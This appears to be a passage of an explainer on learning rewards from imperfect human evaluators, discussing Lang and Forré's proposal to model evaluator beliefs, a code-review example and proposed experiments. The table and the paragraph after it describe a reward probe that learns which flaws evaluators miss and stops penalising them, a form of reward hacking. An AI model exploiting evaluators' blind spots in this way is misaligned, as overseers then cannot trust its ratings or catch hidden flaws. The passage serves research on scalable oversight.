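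On this account, weak-to-strong generalisation without additional techniques uses the same model for the features' true strengths and the strengths the evaluator believes they have, as classical RLHF does. A probe that fits the ratings perfectly therefore reproduces the evaluator's mistakes. Success depends on the training process or the model being biased towards a solution that fits the ratings less well but matches the evaluator's values better.

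In code review, this depends on whether the activations show which flaws are hard to spot.

| Approach | Weight on flaws | Weight on hard-to-spot flaws | Effect of a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, one weight for all flaws | −5 | Not used | −5 |
| Same model, perfect fit | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Accurate evaluator version, small weights preferred | −10 | 0 | −10 |

A probe with one weight for all flaws can't fit both the ratings where the evaluator notices a flaw and those where the evaluator misses one, but it at least gets the sign of the weight right. With a second weight, the probe can predict exactly which flaws the evaluator will miss, and it doesn't penalize them. A more capable language model may therefore give worse results, because its representations better predict the evaluator's mistakes. A version that models the evaluator accurately avoids this by attributing the mistakes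 to the evaluator's beliefs, so the probe doesn't have to attribute them to the evaluator's values.

That advantage disappears if the evaluator version is inaccurate, and Lang and Forré's most precarious assumption, by their own account, is that one can be built. They also suggest combining the proposal with easy-to-hard generalisation, in which developers train only on examples that people judge correctly. Developers could instead keep every example for which the evaluator version is right about the person's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. This should leave more data, but developers would need to know which examples qualify.

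### Testing the proposal

No published experiment seems to have tried the whole procedure. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers have chosen. In a small environment, they could calculate the ambiguity beforehand and predict when recovery should fail. They could then vary how much of each trajectory they hide and compare a reward model given only the observations with one given the full trajectories. This would test the restricted-input option, which is the easiest to build but doesn't help evaluators who lack competence.

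Researchers could test the other options without training a policy. Lang and Forré suggest training a sparse autoencoder on the full version, applying it to the evaluator version, and checking whether the readable features match what the evaluator believes. Plain probes are also worth trying, given the results of Kantamneni and colleagues. But researchers shouldn't retrain the probes for the evaluator version. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained probes for their fine-tuned models because training can rotate the truth direction. That was reasonable for their question, but the reward probe has to work on both versions with the same weights, and retraining would hide a rotation that makes this impossible.

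Another test could borrow from *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), which tells a persona that it doesn't know a particular item and compares its responses to the real item and to a twin. For code review, researchers could write pairs of blocks that differ only in a flaw that evaluators have been shown to miss. If the evaluator version works, the reward probe should score both blocks the same. A lower score for the flawed block would mean that the model's own knowledge is affecting how it represents the evaluator.
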